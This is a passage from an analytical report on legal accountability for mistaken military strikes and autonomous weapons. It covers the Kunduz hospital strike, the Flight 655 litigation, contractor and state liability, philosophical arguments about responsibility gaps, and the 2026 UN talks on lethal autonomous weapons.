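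Article 28 also does not fit a weapon that picks its own targets. The drone swarm in Just Security's example might attack the wrong vehicles after the tank formation scatters, but software cannot form an intent, so it cannot be a subordinate who commits a crime. Some lawyers have proposed treating such a weapon as a subordinate by analogy. That would stretch the article a long way, and the statute requires judges to read the definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. A prosecutor would do better to ask what the commander personally knew when sending the swarm.

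### Negligence and the Kunduz hospital strike

Military law can punish carelessness that the Rome Statute does not cover. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, a service member commits dereliction if, through neglect or "culpable inefficiency", they fail in a duty that they knew about or reasonably should have known about. Someone who tries hard but fails through lack of ability has a defence, which matters if the military never trained them on the console. Negligent homicide, the charge the Navy brought and then dropped against the captain of the McCain, requires only ordinary carelessness that causes a death. More often, commanders reprimand people or remove them from their posts, which requires no trial.

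A US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. General John Campbell, the US commander there, described the sequence of events that November, and US Central Command released a redacted investigation in April 2016. The gunship, an AC-130, had taken off early to answer an urgent call, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. Its data link then failed, so it could not send video or receive updates. The crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a wider orbit, from which the targeting system was less accurate.

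The intended target was an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had occupied. When the crew entered its coordinates, the sensors pointed at an open field more than 300 metres away. The crew looked for a building that fitted the verbal description they had received and chose a large one nearby, which was the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) trauma hospital. When the aircraft later returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates brought the sensors to the correct building. By then the crew were relying on the description, and they continued to do so although they had seen no hostile activity at the hospital.

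The crew's headquarters at Bagram had one more chance to stop the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew sent it the hospital's coordinates. Staff there had the list of protected sites, which included the hospital, but did not notice the match. The gunship fired for about half an hour, and 42 people died.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures that included suspension, removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. The investigation found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the laws of armed conflict, but General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. MSF objected that the penalties were out of proportion to the deaths and asked for an independent inquiry.

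Votel's explanation fits Article 30 if the crew sincerely believed they were firing at the intelligence building. It fits the Galić standard less well, because the sensors and the description had pointed to different places, and a court could reasonably have asked whether the crew recognised the risk in choosing between them. No court considered that question, because the military that carried out the strike also decided whether to prosecute. The ICC had jurisdiction over crimes on Afghan territory because Afghanistan was a member, but in 2021 its prosecutor gave low priority to the alleged crimes of US forces there.

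### Officials who tested or approved the weapon

A tester or approving official is further from the attack and harder to convict. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is normally liable only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and an official who approves a faulty display almost never wants it to kill civilians. A military officer who hides a failed test could face a charge of dereliction of duty or making a false official statement.

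Victims cannot usually sue the official either. Since 1988, the US Westfall Act has made the government, not the employee, the defendant in suits over carelessness at work. The government can then rely on an exception for "discretionary functions", which protects even bad policy choices. Accepting a weapon's known risk to field it sooner is probably such a choice.

The signature that MIL-STD-882E requires for accepting a risk is more useful as evidence than as a means of punishing the official who signed. It records what the official knew and when. If the form lists "crews may misread READY" as an accepted hazard, nobody can later claim that the crew's misreading was unforeseen.

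### Manufacturers

The ICC has jurisdiction only over individuals, not companies, so the main legal threat to a manufacturer is a lawsuit. Two US decisions make such a suit very difficult.

The Supreme Court decided *Boyle v. United Technologies* in June 1988, six days before Vincennes shot down Flight 655. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, had drowned after a crash off Virginia because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

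- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The court reasoned that without the defence, the government would pay for its own protected design choices through higher prices. It added the duty to warn because the defence would otherwise reward contractors for keeping quiet. The dissenting judges objected that the court had created a protection that Congress had declined to enact.

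The conditions leave some room for a suit over a display. The court gave the example of a procurement officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. In that case the government has made no real choice about the hatch, so the defence does not apply. The same could be true of a targeting screen built on commercial mapping software, if nobody in government considered how it shows old data. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a "rubber stamp" is not approval. If the Navy reviewed the Aegis software requirements in one meeting of a few hours, as Matt Jaffe recalled, a plaintiff could have argued that this was not enough. The second condition is also not met if a coding error makes the screen depart from its specification.

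*Koohi v. United States* leaves much less room for such claims when the weapon is used in combat. Relatives of some of the people who died on Flight 655 sued the US government and several companies that had helped to build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. The law that allows suits against the US government excludes claims arising from combat "during time of war", and the judges held that this covered the undeclared naval conflict in the Gulf. They saw no duty of reasonable care towards the people at whom the military directs force, even when it targets them by mistake. The court also dismissed the claims against the manufacturers, because allowing them would have imposed the same duty indirectly.

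As a result, the families never got to argue that the IFF window or the release of track numbers was a design defect, and no court heard evidence on the question.

American service members have little more success. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, *Feres v. United States*, they cannot sue their own government for injuries connected with their service. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Hughes Aircraft missile killed Marines by mistake. Their families sued the company, alleging a manufacturing defect, but a federal court in California dismissed the suit in 1993. Contractors' protection is less secure than the government's, because it depends on judges extending an exception that Congress wrote for the government alone. The Supreme Court had not ruled on that extension when it agreed in 2025 to hear *Hencely v. Fluor*, a soldier's suit against a contractor at Bagram.

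British law is more open to claims of this kind. In *Smith v. Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court let relatives sue over a 2003 incident in which one British tank fired on another. The relatives alleged that the ministry had failed to provide identification equipment and suitable training. The majority held that combat immunity did not automatically cover decisions made far from the battlefield, which is where weapon screens are designed.

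### States

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. This includes the conduct of its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders, so Iran is answerable for the missile operator near Tehran who fired at Flight 752 without authorisation. A state that commits a wrongful act must make full reparation.

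The commission did not settle whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses the state, so the answer depends on the obligation in question. If the rule is to take all feasible precautions, a state whose forces took them and still hit an airliner has arguably not broken it. If the rule is simply not to attack civilian aircraft, the mistake is no excuse. The second reading gives victims a better chance of compensation and gives states a reason to pay for better displays, but states that often fight tend to prefer the first.

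Governments can avoid deciding who is responsible by paying without admitting liability. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the shootdown of Flight 655. They settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. It accepted no legal responsibility, and the court never ruled on the shootdown. After Kunduz, the US military made condolence payments of about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. In 2023, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran over Flight 752. That case could produce a ruling if the parties don't settle.

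### Four fact patterns

Suppose US forces operate the fictional launcher during a conflict and shoot down an airliner. The table gives the likely result for each bearer, depending on what was wrong with the display.

| What happened | Operator | Commander | Tester or approving official | Manufacturer | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The screen correctly read "neutral", and the crew fired | War crime if they read and believed it; discipline if they carelessly missed it | Answers for a crew's crime only if they knew or should have known; otherwise discipline for poor training | Nothing, unless trials had shown that crews miss the label | Nothing | Responsible |
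| The screen read "hostile" because of a defect nobody knew about | Nothing, if they made the checks they had time for | Nothing | Nothing, if testing was reasonable | Suit probably barred by *Koohi* | Disputed; probably pays without admitting liability |
| Someone knew about the defect and did not tell the crew | Nothing | Discipline if they knew and did not pass it on | Discipline for whoever withheld it, though rarely a trial | Loses the *Boyle* defence if it hid the defect; *Koohi* may still bar the victims' suit | Responsible if its own people knew |
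| The label read READY, but the launcher was in automatic and fired | No crime; discipline if training had covered the rule | Discipline possible for ordering a confusing procedure | Probably nothing, despite approving the label | Strong *Boyle* defence if the government approved the label | Probably responsible |

When the display is accurate, responsibility depends on whether the crew took in what it showed. An operator who saw "neutral" but suspected a software fault is an intermediate case, having read the label without believing that the aircraft was civilian. If the label had often been wrong that week, a court might accept that the suspicion was sincere, and the evidence against the operator for ignoring a correct label would be weaker.

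When somebody knew about a defect and did not report it, the crew is less responsible, but how much less depends on who knew. If an earlier watch on the same ship knew, as the investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown found for the IFF resets, discipline within the crew makes sense. If the manufacturer knew, the government might recover money under the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors that knowingly submit false claims for payment, but the victims would receive none of it. A state will also find it hard to argue that it made a reasonable mistake when one of its own offices had the correct information, even if the crew did not.

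The misleading label is the most troubling case. The software did what its specification required, the government approved the specification, and the crew understood the word in its ordinary sense, so everyone has a defence. In practice, the person most likely to be blamed may be whoever gave the last order, like the tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the 2003 F/A-18 loss. A mode table would change this result more than any new legal rule, because someone would have had to sign a row stating that "set ready" fires the launcher in automatic mode.

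### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that machines which learn or choose targets create cases in which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias argued more generally in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so its makers cannot fully predict it and its operators cannot fully control it. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

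Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, then argues that no one can be held responsible when a weapon chooses its own targets. The programmers did not make the weapon's choice and may have warned that it could choose badly. The commander sent the weapon but could not control which target it picked, so blaming the commander would be arbitrary. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical and compares them with child soldiers, who act with some independence but cannot bear full responsibility.

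In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller give one of the best replies to the argument that nobody can be responsible for a weapon's unpredictable errors. Engineers cannot predict which bridge will fail, but they can be responsible for keeping the risk of failure below an agreed tolerance. If a weapon kills outside its tolerance, whoever built or used it badly is to blame. If it kills within a tolerance that was justified, the death may be a tragedy for which nobody deserves blame, as with many other accidents in war. A detector's false-alarm rate is a tolerance of this kind. Nobody can foresee which bus the detector will label a tank, but the person who chose the threshold and the person who accepted the test results can be responsible for how often such errors happen.

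This answers much of Matthias's argument, since it replaces control over each act with control over a measurable risk. It works only if the risk is measured well, and testers rarely have enough trials to establish a low failure rate. It also won't satisfy anyone who shares Sparrow's premise that every death needs a responsible person. But under that premise, much ordinary warfare would also be wrong. The gunship at Kunduz had a human crew who selected the target themselves, yet no one was criminally charged over the attack.

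Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes requiring states to compensate people for serious wrongs that their autonomous weapons cause, even if no individual had criminal intent. This would provide compensation in cases of an unknown defect or a misleading label, where the table shows victims faring worst. It would not establish any individual's guilt, and a wealthy state might treat the payments as a running cost. Even so, having to pay for each wrongful shot would give a government a reason to fund better displays, a reason it lacks when *Koohi* bars the suit and it can settle without admitting liability.

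### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include Three Mile Island, where early accounts emphasised operator error more than the misleading valve light, and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

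But operators sometimes do have control and misuse it. If the law excused anyone who worked with automation, crews would have less reason to question a symbol on the display, and commanders would have less reason to train crews. Criminal law also protects operators more than the metaphor suggests, because a sincere mistake defeats a charge of intentional killing.

Military practice only partly supports Elish. The military disciplined admirals after the McCain collision and a general after Kunduz, so blame often reaches commanders. It seldom reaches the people who designed, bought or approved the controls, as the McCain and Vincennes cases illustrate. The crumple zone may therefore be the whole crew and its commanders more than the individual operator.

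### What the UN talks have agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states, has been the main forum for negotiating rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Its expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains elements of a possible instrument, "without prejudging its nature", so they are not binding.

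*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the agreed description of these systems. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Without those words, Sari argues, networked software that only feeds a targeting process might count as part of the weapon and need a legal review. This could include programs like Maven, which the US directive may not cover. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new wording meant the same as the old, so states may well disagree later about what it means.

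In a United Nations transcript of the group's closing discussions, the chair also explains that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers intended. A specific group of targets means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it decides which objects to attack, it still counts as autonomous. The US definition is similar but depends on the word "intended". A drone like the Altius, with an autonomous setting that its owner leaves off, could therefore be semi-autonomous under the US definition and autonomous under the group's description.

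The CCW Group of Governmental Experts agreed that complying with the laws of war requires "control and human judgment", and listed measures to support it. The word order was contentious. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to attach "human" to both nouns. In the final text, "human" qualifies only "judgment", so a government could claim that software supplies the control. Italy's delegate described the human role as direct or indirect. Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant human control.

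The agreed elements also include measures on responsibility and accountability. The group had already accepted in 2019 that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that states need human control partly to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. Human control serves that purpose only if the person in control had accurate information. It would be unfair to blame the operator of the launcher with the hidden mode, even though that person would be easy to identify.

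France told a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the experts had left several issues for later, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, the technical details of testing, and how to put accountability into practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

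The main states' positions before the November conference were as follows.

| State | Position |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Welcomed the text; wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges of practice |
| Russia | Existing law is enough; human control matters, but each state should choose its form |
| China | A mandate for further work that all states can accept |
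| United Kingdom | A new mandate that keeps the consensus |
| India | More deliberation, without stigmatising the technology |
| France | Open to negotiating an instrument, but willing to accept less |
| Austria and South Africa | A mandate to negotiate, since more discussion alone would not be enough |
| Türkiye | The work should not become the basis for a binding treaty |

Part of this dispute is about the responsibility gap. In a March report by ThePrint, In den Bosch explained that supporters of new rules see gaps in accountability because the laws of war place obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Russia answers that existing law fully applies. That is correct, but existing law also applied to Flight 655 and Kunduz, and neither case led to a trial.

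The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that goes further than existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a weapon may fail to recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The status of these objects seldom changes, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be civilian again by the time the weapon arrives. The restriction would therefore also reduce the harm from outdated display labels. It would not have saved Flight 655, because the crew that shot it down thought it was a fighter.

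The ICRC also asked the group to keep the draft requirements that a weapon's functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These terms are the most relevant to an investigator comparing a screen with a log. In den Bosch, presenting the final report, spoke more generally of a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed one, and campaigners counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to it. The convention works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, blocked the proposal. The United States favoured voluntary norms. ABC News'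 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states compromised by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and to decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. The expert group will meet again in 2027, and France wants it to take up the practical side of accountability, among other subjects.
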